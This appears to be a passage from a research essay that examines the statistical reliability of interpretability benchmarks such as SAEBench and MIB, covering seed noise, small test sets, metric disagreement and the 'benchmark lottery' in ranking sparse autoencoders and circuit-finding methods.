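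Even without many rival teams, an optimiser can put pressure on a benchmark. DAS, the supervised reference method in the causal variable track, uses gradient descent to optimise very nearly the quantity that the benchmark scores. One team with an optimiser can search far more possibilities in an afternoon than hundreds of teams could submit. When the team in that track added non-linear functions to DAS, its average accuracy rose from 58 to 70 per cent on a test of whether a method can isolate a city's country in Llama-3.1 8B.

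Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear featurizer may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. A private test set does not prevent this, because a featurizer that computes the answer itself will also do so on new examples. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle concern only whether a score holds on new data of the same kind, not whether it measures the right thing.

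### Where the comparison with NLP breaks down

Interpretability has no answer key, which makes the case against leaderboards stronger there. People who use a translation system notice bad translations, and their complaints eventually reach its developers, but a researcher who uses a poor dictionary of latents may simply publish a wrong account of the model. The lack of an answer key also limits how far Hardt's defence of leaderboards applies. Recht and colleagues could collect new photographs and ask people what was in them, but researchers have no comparable way to collect a new set of true features for Gemma-2-2B.

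Having few competitors keeps the number of evaluations on each test set low, but it also means few people check one another's results. ImageNet is trusted partly because hundreds of groups ran one another's models and would have noticed if the rankings were unreliable.

If an SAE led on all eight of SAEBench's metrics, the result would be hard to attribute to a trick, since a trick that raises one metric may lower another. Leading on at least one is much easier. If two SAEs were equally good and each metric were an independent coin flip, the newer one would win on at least one metric 255 times out of 256. The real metrics are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but an author who reports only the favourable ones is selecting among metrics as companies on Chatbot Arena selected among model versions. Liao and colleagues found that machine learning papers used 2.2 metrics on average, so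 most authors outside interpretability have had fewer to choose from.

### The case for more benchmarks

Some interpretability researchers think the field's real problem is that it has had too few benchmarks. Elsewhere in machine learning, a method that does not raise accuracy usually disappears without anyone having to argue against it. Interpretability had no such filter for most of its history. Several of its techniques, including saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision), attracted great interest, and other people had built on them before follow-up work showed that many of the apparent insights were unreliable.

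A neuroscience study shows how convincing a wrong account can be. Researchers applied the field's standard analysis methods to a simple microprocessor whose design is completely known. The methods produced plausible patterns but did not reveal how the chip worked. Without the design to compare against, the researchers would have had no obvious reason to doubt the results.

NLP's history gives this view some support. After damning reviews in the 1960s, American funding for speech recognition and machine translation largely dried up. Funding returned in the mid-1980s and lasted about three decades. The linguist Mark Liberman credits this to the programme manager Charles Wayne's emphasis on shared evaluation, which let funders see whether their money was producing results.

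Some people who want such a filter doubt that interpretability can have one. A benchmark needs models whose mechanisms are known, but researchers can't be sure what algorithm a normally trained model has learned, and a model forced to learn a chosen algorithm may not resemble a normal one. MIB uses both kinds, one artificial model with a known mechanism and four ordinary models, which spreads the risk without removing it. It therefore seems right to want these benchmarks but still doubt any particular score on them, especially a small lead.

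### Five predictions

The general argument is too vague to test against SAEBench and MIB, but it implies five more specific claims, each about a way a score can rise, or appear to rise, without a better method. In the table, reseed noise is the variation in score when someone evaluates the same object again with a different random seed. A null baseline is a random or deliberately crippled method that should score badly. A tuned baseline is an older or simpler method given as much care and computing time as the new one.

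| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise:** many reported differences between methods are too small to mean anything | Reseed noise is as large as the usual gap between leading methods | Gaps are several times larger than reseed noise, and the order holds across seeds |
| **Lottery:** the choice of test decides which method wins | The leader changes with the metric, task, model or setting | Methods finish in much the same order on most metrics and models |
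| **Artifacts:** a method can score well without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure | Null baselines score close to serious methods | Null baselines score near the bottom of the scale |
| **Unexplained gains:** researchers report higher scores without establishing what caused them | Most papers change several things at once and test none of them separately | Most papers isolate the cause, and their explanation predicts results elsewhere |
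| **Weak baselines:** new methods win because the older ones got less care | The advantage shrinks or vanishes against tuned baselines | The advantage survives when both sides get equal tuning |

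## Differences smaller than the noise in the score

The noise prediction is the easiest of the five to test because it needs no answer key. A researcher repeats a measurement and sees how much the score changes. The result depends on what the researcher repeats, because several sources of randomness affect a benchmark score.

Reseed noise comes from the evaluation, because the program that scores an SAE uses random numbers to choose texts and train probes. Training-seed noise comes from the method, because an SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained the same way end up different. Sampling error comes from the finite test set. A method that would succeed on 90 per cent of all possible questions may well succeed on 84 or 96 per cent of a particular set of fifty.

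To show that one SAE is better than another, a researcher needs a score difference larger than the reseed noise and the sampling error. If the claim is about architectures, the difference also has to exceed the training-seed noise, because a single SAE's high score may come from a lucky training seed.

### Seeds and small test sets in NLP

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, re-examined two programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had reported a score of 91.21 for their program and called it a significant improvement over the 90.94 reported for a program by Lample and colleagues. Reimers and Gurevych ran Ma and Hovy's program 86 times and Lample and colleagues' 41 times, changing only the random seed. Ma and Hovy's program had the lower median score, 90.64 against 90.81, and none of its runs reached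 the published 91.21.

Using separate development data to choose among runs, the usual safeguard, did not help much. The rival program's best run on the development data scored only 90.31 on the test. Reimers and Gurevych also trained hundreds of differently configured networks on the same task, training each one twice with different seeds. The typical gap between the two runs was 0.38 points, larger than the 0.27-point gap between the two published scores.

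Small test sets cause a similar problem. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference, and researchers often treat 80 per cent as the minimum. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest gain detectable with that power on each task in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point, but papers that claimed a record reported an average gain of 0.6. The typical gain was also too small on the two other small test sets, but large enough on all the bigger ones. Overall, Card and colleagues estimated that 46 per cent of the published comparisons had adequate power.

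Low power hides real improvements and also means that the gains that pass a significance test are exaggerated on average, because a small gain can pass only when a lucky sample makes it look larger. A field that publishes only significant results therefore accumulates inflated ones, even if everybody is honest.

### Evaluating one SAE five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin applied the same kind of scrutiny to SAEBench, which he co-authored. His three tests measure reseed noise, check whether the metrics can distinguish between SAEs as training proceeds, and compare the metrics with known answers on artificial data.

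For the reseed test, Chanin took a finished SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He ran each evaluation on it five times with different seeds. Since the SAE never changed, any variation in its score was noise. The table shows selected results, including those for sae-probes, the newer version of sparse probing in SAEBench's software, which uses 113 yes-or-no tasks. "Top-50" means the evaluator switched off 50 latents.

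| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

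The last column is for someone who evaluates two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the higher score means anything. If the noise in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and the two seeds are independent, the difference between the scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, so the calculation substitutes $s$, the standard deviation of the five runs. An estimate from five runs is rough, and Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for that. Its cut-off for a 95 per cent test is 2.78, against 1.96 if $\sigma$ were known. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

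$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

If the two SAEs were equally good, a gap this large would appear only one time in twenty.

For TPP with 50 latents, $s$ is 0.021, the threshold is 0.083, and the SAE scores 0.094. A rival SAE would have to score at least 0.177, nearly twice as much, for a single evaluation of each to show that it was better. SAEBench presents its main TPP results for 20 latents, where the SAE scores 0.045 and the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.063, so even a rival that scored zero could not reliably be called worse.

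Sparse probing with one latent is much less noisy relative to its score. The threshold is 0.035, so a rival would need to score about 0.757. Gemma Scope's smaller SAE for the same layer, with about 16,000 latents, averaged 0.756 in Chanin's tests. If single runs of the two SAEs happened to match their averages exactly, the smaller one would lead by 0.034, which is just too small a difference to call reliable.

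Repeating the evaluation solves much of this. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, and $t$ also falls as $S$ grows. The paper gives a threshold of roughly $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but its formula gives about $2.3\,s$ and $1.5\,s$. Even at $1.5\,s$, five runs of each SAE are enough to separate the two Gemma Scope SAEs on both metrics. Each run takes 20 to 40 minutes on one high-end GPU, so most people who can train an SAE can also repeat the evaluation.

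Karvonen and colleagues anticipated some of this problem by requiring all SAEBench metrics to be "deterministic and reproducible". Fixing the seed meets that requirement, because the same SAE then always gets the same score. But Reimers and Gurevych had already rejected fixing the seed as a way to compare methods, since nobody can justify choosing one seed over another. An SAE that scores higher than another with seed 42 can score lower with seed 43, even though both results are repeatable.

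If a shared seed gives both SAEs the same sample of texts, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and part of the noise cancels in the difference. The 3.93 rule assumes independent seeds, so it may be too strict for two SAEs evaluated with the same seed.

The thresholds also don't transfer well between SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurements on three more SAEs, from Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1 8B, and says the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two, but his tables show a much wider range for some metrics. For TPP with 20 latents, the standard deviation is 0.021 on the smaller Gemma SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one. Anyone who wants a threshold for a new SAE should probably measure it on that SAE.

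### When the training seed matters more than the design

Reseeding the evaluation of a finished SAE doesn't capture variation between training runs. To include it, Chanin trained twelve Matryoshka SAEs, with three seeds for each of four variants. The variants differ only in how many inner dictionary sizes each training step samples (one, two, three or four). People who build SAEs often make modest design choices like this. He scored every SAE at nine points during training.

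The scores vary for three reasons: the variants differ, seeds within a variant differ, and a single SAE's score moves about from one snapshot to the next. Writing $V$ for the variance from each source, the share that the design explains is

$$\frac{V_{\mathrm{variant}}}{V_{\mathrm{variant}} + V_{\mathrm{seed}} + V_{\mathrm{snapshot}}}$$

In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 0.2 less than once in a thousand trials. It exceeded 0.2 for only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined. Three of the seven are closely related measures of how accurately the SAE copies its input, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL's overall score, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

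For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant explained 5 per cent of the variance in scores and the training seed explained 71 per cent. For SCR with 20 latents, the figures were 15 and 68 per cent. If a researcher trained each variant once and published the SCR scores, the differences between them would mostly reflect the training seed.

On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first with each of the three seeds. Chanin notes that this is no more than chance would produce. Three winners drawn at random from four variants all differ 38 per cent of the time, which would give about thirteen such scores. The nine scores that had the same winner for all three seeds are more informative, because random draws would give about two. Most of these nine measure reconstruction, the traditional quality that SAEBench set out to supplement.

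The count of seven is approximate because the simulation treated the noise in every snapshot as independent, when snapshots from one training run share a seed. Even if the training seed were the only thing that mattered, the variants would appear to explain about a quarter of the variance, because an average over three seeds is not very stable. This makes RAVEL's overall score the doubtful one of the seven. Its variants explained 25 per cent of the variance and its seeds 26 per cent, and the ranking of the variants was barely consistent across seeds. The two sae-probes scores are safer, since seeds explained only 8 and 9 per cent of their variance.

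The experiment may not reveal a flaw in the metrics, because nobody knows whether the four variants differ in quality. If they are equally good, a sound metric should fail to separate them, and anyone who announced a winner would be at fault. Either way, a small lead on most SAEBench metrics is poor evidence for a design choice when each design was trained only once.

### Quiet metrics and large differences

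Some metrics are much less noisy. The standard deviation of sae-probes with one latent is about an eighth of that of ordinary sparse probing. Part of the improvement comes from averaging over 113 tasks instead of 35, but if the noise in each task were independent, that change would cut the standard deviation by less than half. The rest may come from how sae-probes trains its classifiers. It penalises large weights and tunes the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data to check the result. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested and a model for fixing the others.

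RAVEL's overall score has low noise for a different reason. The score is the average of two parts, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across the five runs, but the standard deviation of the average was only 0.001. This can happen only if the parts move in opposite directions and their errors cancel, so that a run which changes more of the intended facts also disturbs more of the others. An author who reported just one part would have a much noisier number.

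Large differences between SAEs can also be detected despite the noise. Chanin trained another four SAEs for five times as long, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of either 50 or 100. For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation between snapshots of one SAE. A ratio of 1 means the differences are no bigger than the fluctuations. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing with one latent, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Even for SCR, it was at least 3.5 at settings up to 20 latents. Reconstruction error had by far the highest ratio, at 14.2.

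These ratios look somewhat better than they should because he trained each of the four SAEs only once, which leaves out training-seed noise. But they fit the advice from Karvonen and colleagues to test several values of L0, partly to rule out statistical noise. An architecture that scores highest at six values of L0 has in effect done so in six different training runs. The broad differences between architectures in SAEBench are therefore much better supported than a comparison between two neighbouring points on the same plot.

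The audit's own samples are small. It used three training seeds, the minimum for estimating this kind of variance, and both sets of training runs used only one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka variants trained on only 300 million tokens, so they may not have fully converged, and the differences between them could grow or disappear with longer training.

### Fifty questions in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the second benchmark, concludes that the benchmark shows "clear differentiation between methods". Sampling error gives little reason to doubt this for most of the tasks, because their private test sets have between 586 and 1,188 examples. The exception is the multiple-choice task, whose private test set has 50 examples.

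For a method with a true accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

At 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 8 points each way. At 77 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 6 points.

On this task, the gains in the 2025 competition were smaller than that. DAS, the supervised reference method, isolated the position of the right answer in Llama-3.1 8B with an average accuracy of 77 per cent, and the non-linear version raised this to 81. For the answer itself, the two versions scored 94 and 95. Arad and colleagues report no error bars. By contrast, the rise from 58 to 70 per cent on the country task was measured on about 1,000 examples and is nearly six standard errors, so chance does not plausibly explain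 it.

The true uncertainty on the multiple-choice task could be somewhat larger or smaller than this formula gives. Mueller and colleagues discard any question that the model answers wrongly without intervention, so fewer than 50 may remain. But the published score averages over several kinds of counterfactual and many layers, which reduces the noise but can't eliminate it, because the same few questions recur each time.

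Pairing the two methods' answers to each question would make smaller differences detectable. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues recommend for comparing classifiers, uses only the questions on which the methods disagree, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose two methods are 90 per cent accurate on 1,000 questions and disagree on 4 per cent of them. A researcher who treated their scores as if they came from separate test sets would need a lead of about 2.6 points for statistical significance, but one who paired the answers would need only about 1.2.

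Even with pairing, 50 questions are too few to detect a small lead. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin flip. Five disagreements that all favour the same method would occur by chance 6 per cent of the time, and six would 3 per cent of the time. A lead of fewer than six questions, or 12 points, therefore can't be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The simplest remedy is to write more questions, which should not be difficult because the existing ones ask about the colours of objects and come from a template.

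### Circuits that change with the data

The circuit track raises a further problem because each method produces a structure as well as a score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much that structure depends on which examples a researcher uses to find it. They studied edge attribution patching and its variants, which include most of MIB's strongest circuit methods. These methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients and average the estimates over a dataset.

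Méloux and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets of the same size from the original, sampling with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They used each one to search for a circuit in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on up to three tasks: indirect object identification, matching a verb to a singular or plural noun, and completing a range of years with a later year. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

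The average index was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their connections. The index ranged from 1 for verb agreement in GPT-2, where the circuits were identical every time, to 0.33 for the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where two circuits of equal size would share half their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of their eight combinations of model and task reached it.

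They trace the instability back to the importance scores of individual connections. In GPT-2 Small, where it was feasible to measure each connection's effect exactly, the effect's standard deviation from one input to the next was often about half its average. With the fast gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. But averaging over 1,000 inputs shrinks the error by a factor of about 32, so a noisy connection can still have a well-measured average. The instability comes mainly from the final cut-off, where many connections have nearly equal averages and small errors can change which ones are included in the circuit.

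Changing the method's settings had a larger effect than changing the data. Across seven configurations on the years task, one circuit's index with the most typical circuit was only 0.09. Yet six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model equally often, on about 20 per cent of inputs. MIB measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so it could give similar scores to circuits that have almost nothing in common. Even if the ranking of methods on MIB were stable, the top method might still find different circuits when its settings or the data changed.

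Some of this instability may come from poor circuits. On indirect object identification, the circuits from the seven configurations had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the instruction-tuned Llama on at least 69 per cent of inputs. In circuits that small, swapping two connections changes the index a great deal. The index also counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of important connections when the minor ones vary. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts or generated new datasets instead of resampling the old one, the index rose to about 0.8.

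One team in the MIB competition used this kind of variation to choose which connections to drop. It resampled the training data and removed every connection whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. According to Arad and colleagues, this step was part of the method that did especially well on CMD.

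## When the choice of test decides the winner

A ranking can be reproducible and still depend on the choice of tests. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for the general problem that a method can look superior for reasons other than its merit. Of these reasons, they study the choice of tasks most closely.

A formula separates this problem from noise. Suppose a benchmark averages each method's scores over several tasks. With $s_{m,t}$ for the score of method $m$ on task $t$, and $w_t$ for the weight of that task, the overall score is

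$$S_m = \sum_t w_t\, s_{m,t}$$

More test questions or more seeds will reduce the noise in each score $s_{m,t}$, but they can't determine how much each task should count. People choose those weights, and leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero.

If method A beats method B on every task, A ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. If each beats the other on at least one task, their order depends on the weights. So the lottery matters less in a field where one method wins on nearly every task, and more where a reasonable change of tasks would reorder the leaders.

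### Re-scoring old leaderboards

A model's overall SuperGLUE score is its average across eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues recomputed this average for about 55 models on every possible subset of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

First place was fairly stable, since about 49 of the 55 models never reached it, but the places just below it were not. Many of these models are small variations on the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, so some of the reshuffling may be noise between models that perform almost equally well.

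For other suites, Dehghani and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

"The Benchmark Lottery" compared 32 image models on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. On average, the ranking on a single task had a correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means that roughly 80 per cent of pairs of models were in the same order in both. On some tasks the correlation was negative. The benchmark sorts its tasks into three groups (ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the layout of scenes), and the best model varied by group.

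On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that read long inputs, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately. Leaving out one task put a second model in first place, and leaving out a different task instead put a third model there. An average favours a model that is fairly good at everything, but a user with only one of the tasks to do would prefer the model that is best at it.

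Noise is a less likely explanation for their results on RL Unplugged, where systems learn to act from recorded data. They chose this setting partly because scores vary less between seeds than when systems learn by trial and error. Seven systems played 46 Atari games, and the average correlation between the ranking on one game and the overall ranking was only 0.49. The choice between mean and median also mattered, because systems score orders of magnitude higher than people in a few games, and those games dominate the mean but have little effect on the median.

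### How a field settles on its tasks

Researchers don't choose their tasks at random. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and every one used GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. By their count, seven of GLUE's eight tasks ask a model to relate two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A Transformer can read both texts together and connect words across them, so a design that encodes each text separately is at a disadvantage, even if it represents a single text just as well.

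Reviewers then reinforce the choice by asking why a paper has no results on the well-known benchmark. Later entrants also have to match the tricks that earlier ones accumulated, which puts a new kind of model that can't use them at a disadvantage. On GLUE, for instance, researchers found that training first on one large sentence-comparison dataset raised scores on two smaller ones, and this became standard practice.

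Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different but equally plausible set of tasks might have encouraged other designs, such as convolutional networks for text. Nobody can test this directly. Transformers also came to dominate text generation, which is not a matching task, so GLUE is unlikely to be the main reason for their success.

Having no standard tasks may be worse. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no agreed metric or way to split the data, and Dehghani and colleagues cite a case where changing the metric swaps the ranking of the same methods. Researchers can then look for a test that suits their method, perhaps without realising it, which Dehghani and colleagues call "rigging the lottery". A shared suite at least fixes the tests before anyone proposes a new method.

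### Matryoshka's five wins out of eight

Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE scored best of the architectures on five of SAEBench's eight metrics (feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200. They put its advantage on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40 per cent, much larger than the reseed noise on SCR.

The traditional measure of an SAE is how well it reconstructs the model's activations at a given sparsity. By that measure, the Matryoshka SAE ranks fifth of seven designs at L0 below 100. BatchTopK SAEs do best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU.

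ReLU SAEs come last on reconstruction, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 get the highest scores on single-latent probing. An L0 that high is outside the range researchers normally use, so whether this exception appears depends on how wide a range of L0 the benchmark includes. The ranking of P-anneal and Gated SAEs also depends on the test, since P-anneal SAEs do consistently better than Gated SAEs on absorption and consistently worse on reconstruction.

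Whether a larger dictionary is an improvement also depends on the metric. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores. It made absorption worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and lowered SCR for most of the other architectures. Karvonen and colleagues use 65,000 latents for their main comparisons, so Matryoshka's lead there is larger than it would be with small dictionaries.

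Matryoshka won five of the eight tests, but those five have a lot in common. They all start from concepts that people chose in advance, such as first letters, professions or the country a city is in, and measure how cleanly the latents separate them. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP also share a source of text, the labelled biographies. The Matryoshka design is meant to stop broad concepts from breaking up into narrow ones, so these tests suit it much as GLUE's sentence pairs suited Transformers. A suite with five measures of reconstruction would have favoured BatchTopK.

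Karvonen and colleagues had a good reason to choose these tests, because people who use SAEs often want to find or remove a particular concept. But the number of wins still depends on how many such tests they included. That number is less informative than the finding that Matryoshka SAEs isolate labelled concepts better and reconstruct activations slightly worse.

### A different model, and a closer look at the agreement

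The results also depend on the language model. On Pythia-160M, the smaller of SAEBench's two main models, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears. The patterns on TPP, sparse probing and absorption also change substantially, while the reconstruction patterns stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues think a small model probably represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these metrics to work, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B.

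That explanation is plausible and testable. Probes trained on Pythia's full activation vectors would show how well the model represents each concept before any SAE is involved. If probes did nearly as well on Pythia as on Gemma, weakly represented concepts could not explain the change, and Matryoshka's lead on SCR would look specific to one model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured the agreement between metrics using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. He left out metrics that fluctuated more during training than they differed between SAEs. The overall correlation between metrics was 0.44 for his four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differ widely, and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

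The lower figure is weaker evidence than it looks that the choice of test decides the winner, because noise alone would produce it if the variants are equally good. The 0.44 figure is stronger evidence, because those SAEs differ by more than the noise in their scores and the metrics still agree only moderately.

Chanin also found that two settings of a single metric, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4 on the Matryoshka variants. With only four designs to rank, this could easily be an accident, since two random orderings of four items correlate at −0.4 or lower in 9 cases out of 24. SCR and TPP also ranked SAEs inconsistently when he switched off a few latents and when he switched off many. He recommends dropping both metrics, which would leave Matryoshka with three wins out of six.

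### The best layer or the average layer

In MIB's causal variable track, how the results are summarised can almost reverse the ranking of methods. Each method tries to locate a variable at several layers of a model, and Mueller and colleagues report both the average accuracy across layers and the accuracy at the best layer. The table shows their results for Gemma-2 on ARC Easy, the easier part of the science questions, where the variable is the letter the model gives as its answer.

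| Method | Average over layers (%) | Best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS (learns directions from labelled examples) | 88 | 94 |
| DBM (selects original dimensions) | 82 | 99 |
| PCA with a learned selection | 78 | 98 |
| SAE with a learned selection | 70 | 89 |
| Full vector (swaps everything) | 63 | 100 |

By the average, DAS is first and the full-vector baseline last. By the best layer, the full vector is first and DAS fourth.

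The baseline gets its perfect score without learning anything about the model. At the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden vector into its next word. Swapping that whole vector swaps the answer, so Mueller and colleagues call success there "logically guaranteed". At most other places, the vector also holds the position of the right option, so swapping all of it changes both the answer and the position.

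This reversal is mostly confined to the answer variable. Mueller and colleagues report accuracies for 18 combinations of task, model and variable, and DAS has the highest average on 17 of them. The exception is the carried digit in Gemma-2, where every method performs at about chance. DAS is first or tied for first on 13 combinations when methods are compared by their best layer. Four of the other five involve the answer variable, for which the full vector always reaches 99 or 100 per cent. DAS leads or ties on both average and best-layer accuracy in all five cases where the variable is the position of the correct option.

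So the ranking of methods in this track is quite stable unless methods are judged by their best layer on a variable that is trivially available at the end. The public leaderboard avoids this mistake by averaging across layers. But the average includes layers where the model may not store the variable at all, and a method flexible enough to force the expected output there would gain points for it.

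### Two scores for one method

In the circuit track, CPR and CMD rank two related methods in opposite orders on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1. Both methods estimate importance from gradients averaged over several steps, but one selects individual units inside the model's components and the other selects connections between components. Selecting units scores better on CPR (1.87 vs. 1.05, higher is better), while selecting connections scores better on CMD (0.14 vs. 0.33, lower is better).

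The test sets for this task are small, but the difference looks real because it repeats on the private test set, where the CPR scores are 1.84 and 0.95 and the CMD scores are again 0.33 and 0.14.

The two scores for the unit-level method can't describe the same circuits, though. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness $f$ and 1, and that can never be smaller than the distance between the average of $f$ and 1:

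$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk \;\ge\; \left\lvert \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - f(C_k)\bigr)\,dk \right\rvert = \lvert 1 - \mathrm{CPR}\rvert$$

If both metrics were computed on the same circuits, a CPR of 1.87 would require a CMD of at least 0.87, but the reported CMD is 0.33. According to their appendix, Mueller and colleagues compute CPR on circuits built from the parts with the highest scores, which push towards the right answer, and CMD on circuits built from the parts with the largest scores in either direction.

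A method can therefore do well on both leaderboards without finding circuits that are good in both respects. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the method with the best CPR in the 2025 competition had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03, but no single set of circuits could have both scores.

CMD and CPR usually agree on whether selecting units or connections works better. Selecting connections wins on CMD in all 11 combinations of task and model. On CPR it wins in eight, ties in one and loses in two, both of them multiple-choice. On CMD, some version of edge attribution patching (the gradient method that selects connections) using counterfactual prompts has the best or joint-best score in 10 of the 11. The leading family of methods hardly changes, although the leading version varies, as rankings did near the top of ImageNet.

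### Methods that work on GPT-2

The clearest case of a lottery in MIB comes from changing the model while keeping the task the same. Exact edge patching measures each connection's effect by corrupting it and rerunning the model, instead of estimating the effect from gradients. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, it has the best CMD of any method Mueller and colleagues tested, 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.49, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the worse result could be because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

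A competition entry that scores whole paths through the model has a similar record. Arad and colleagues report a CPR on this task of 2.24 in GPT-2 and 0.35 in Qwen-2.5, where a random circuit scores 0.28.

Researchers have studied both GPT-2 Small and this task for years, and they often introduced new circuit methods with results on only one or two tasks and models. A researcher who did the same could have published either method as a success. A benchmark with several models makes this mistake harder to make, so the evidence for a lottery here also supports using MIB.

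### No clear winner in the competition

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best circuit method appears to depend on the metric, since the hybrid of existing methods led on CPR and the method that chose connections more carefully led on CMD. On the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, the connection-choosing method beat a standard version of edge attribution patching on CPR, by 1.22 to 1.05, but lost badly on CMD, by 0.45 to 0.14. The unit-level method's result reversed in the same way.

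The teams also entered different combinations of task and model. Of the 11 combinations, the hybrid has scores for three and the connection-choosing method for nine. On the three they share, the connection-choosing method is ahead on CMD by 0.01 twice and behind by 0.04 once, so its reputation for good CMD scores comes largely from combinations the other team never entered. A team may have skipped combinations only because it ran out of computing time, but averaging whatever each team submitted still compares them on different tests. The leaderboard's filters are useful mainly because they let readers restrict the average to shared combinations.

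Even the choice between two test sets of the same kind can decide a close comparison. Arad and colleagues label their results as private-test scores, but their figures for the older methods match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. For indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, the connection-choosing method's CPR of 1.71 is higher than the standard method's public score of 1.63 but lower than its private score of 1.73.

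### When a reversal is useful information

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that different metrics are supposed to rank methods differently. A fast car and a car that is cheap to run win different tests, and a buyer learns something from both. Mueller and colleagues make this argument for CPR and CMD, which separate two aims that researchers had been calling "faithfulness".

This is a good defence of the disagreement between CPR and CMD, and of Matryoshka's mixed record on concepts and reconstruction. In both cases the metrics measure different things, each reasonable to want, and the benchmark's designers explained the difference alongside the scores. Readers who know what they need can choose the metric that suits their purpose.

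A difference in purpose can't explain a reversal when the tests measure the same thing. Exact patching, for example, serves the same purpose in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. The full-vector baseline's best-layer score for the answer variable doesn't count as a second strength, because anyone could predict it without running the experiment. Matryoshka's lost advantage on Pythia is excusable only if the small model lacks the concepts being tested.

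The disagreement between SCR and TPP is harder to resolve. Karvonen and colleagues designed both to test whether a small group of latents holds a concept, yet TPP scores are highest at L0 above 400 and SCR scores are not. They were surprised by this and suggest that very sparse SAEs may combine several concepts in one latent. That might explain the TPP result, but not why SCR behaves differently. Without an explanation, researchers have no principled way to choose between the metrics when they disagree.

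The defence is most convincing when an author names the purpose and the metric before running the experiment.

### A second suite for sparse autoencoders

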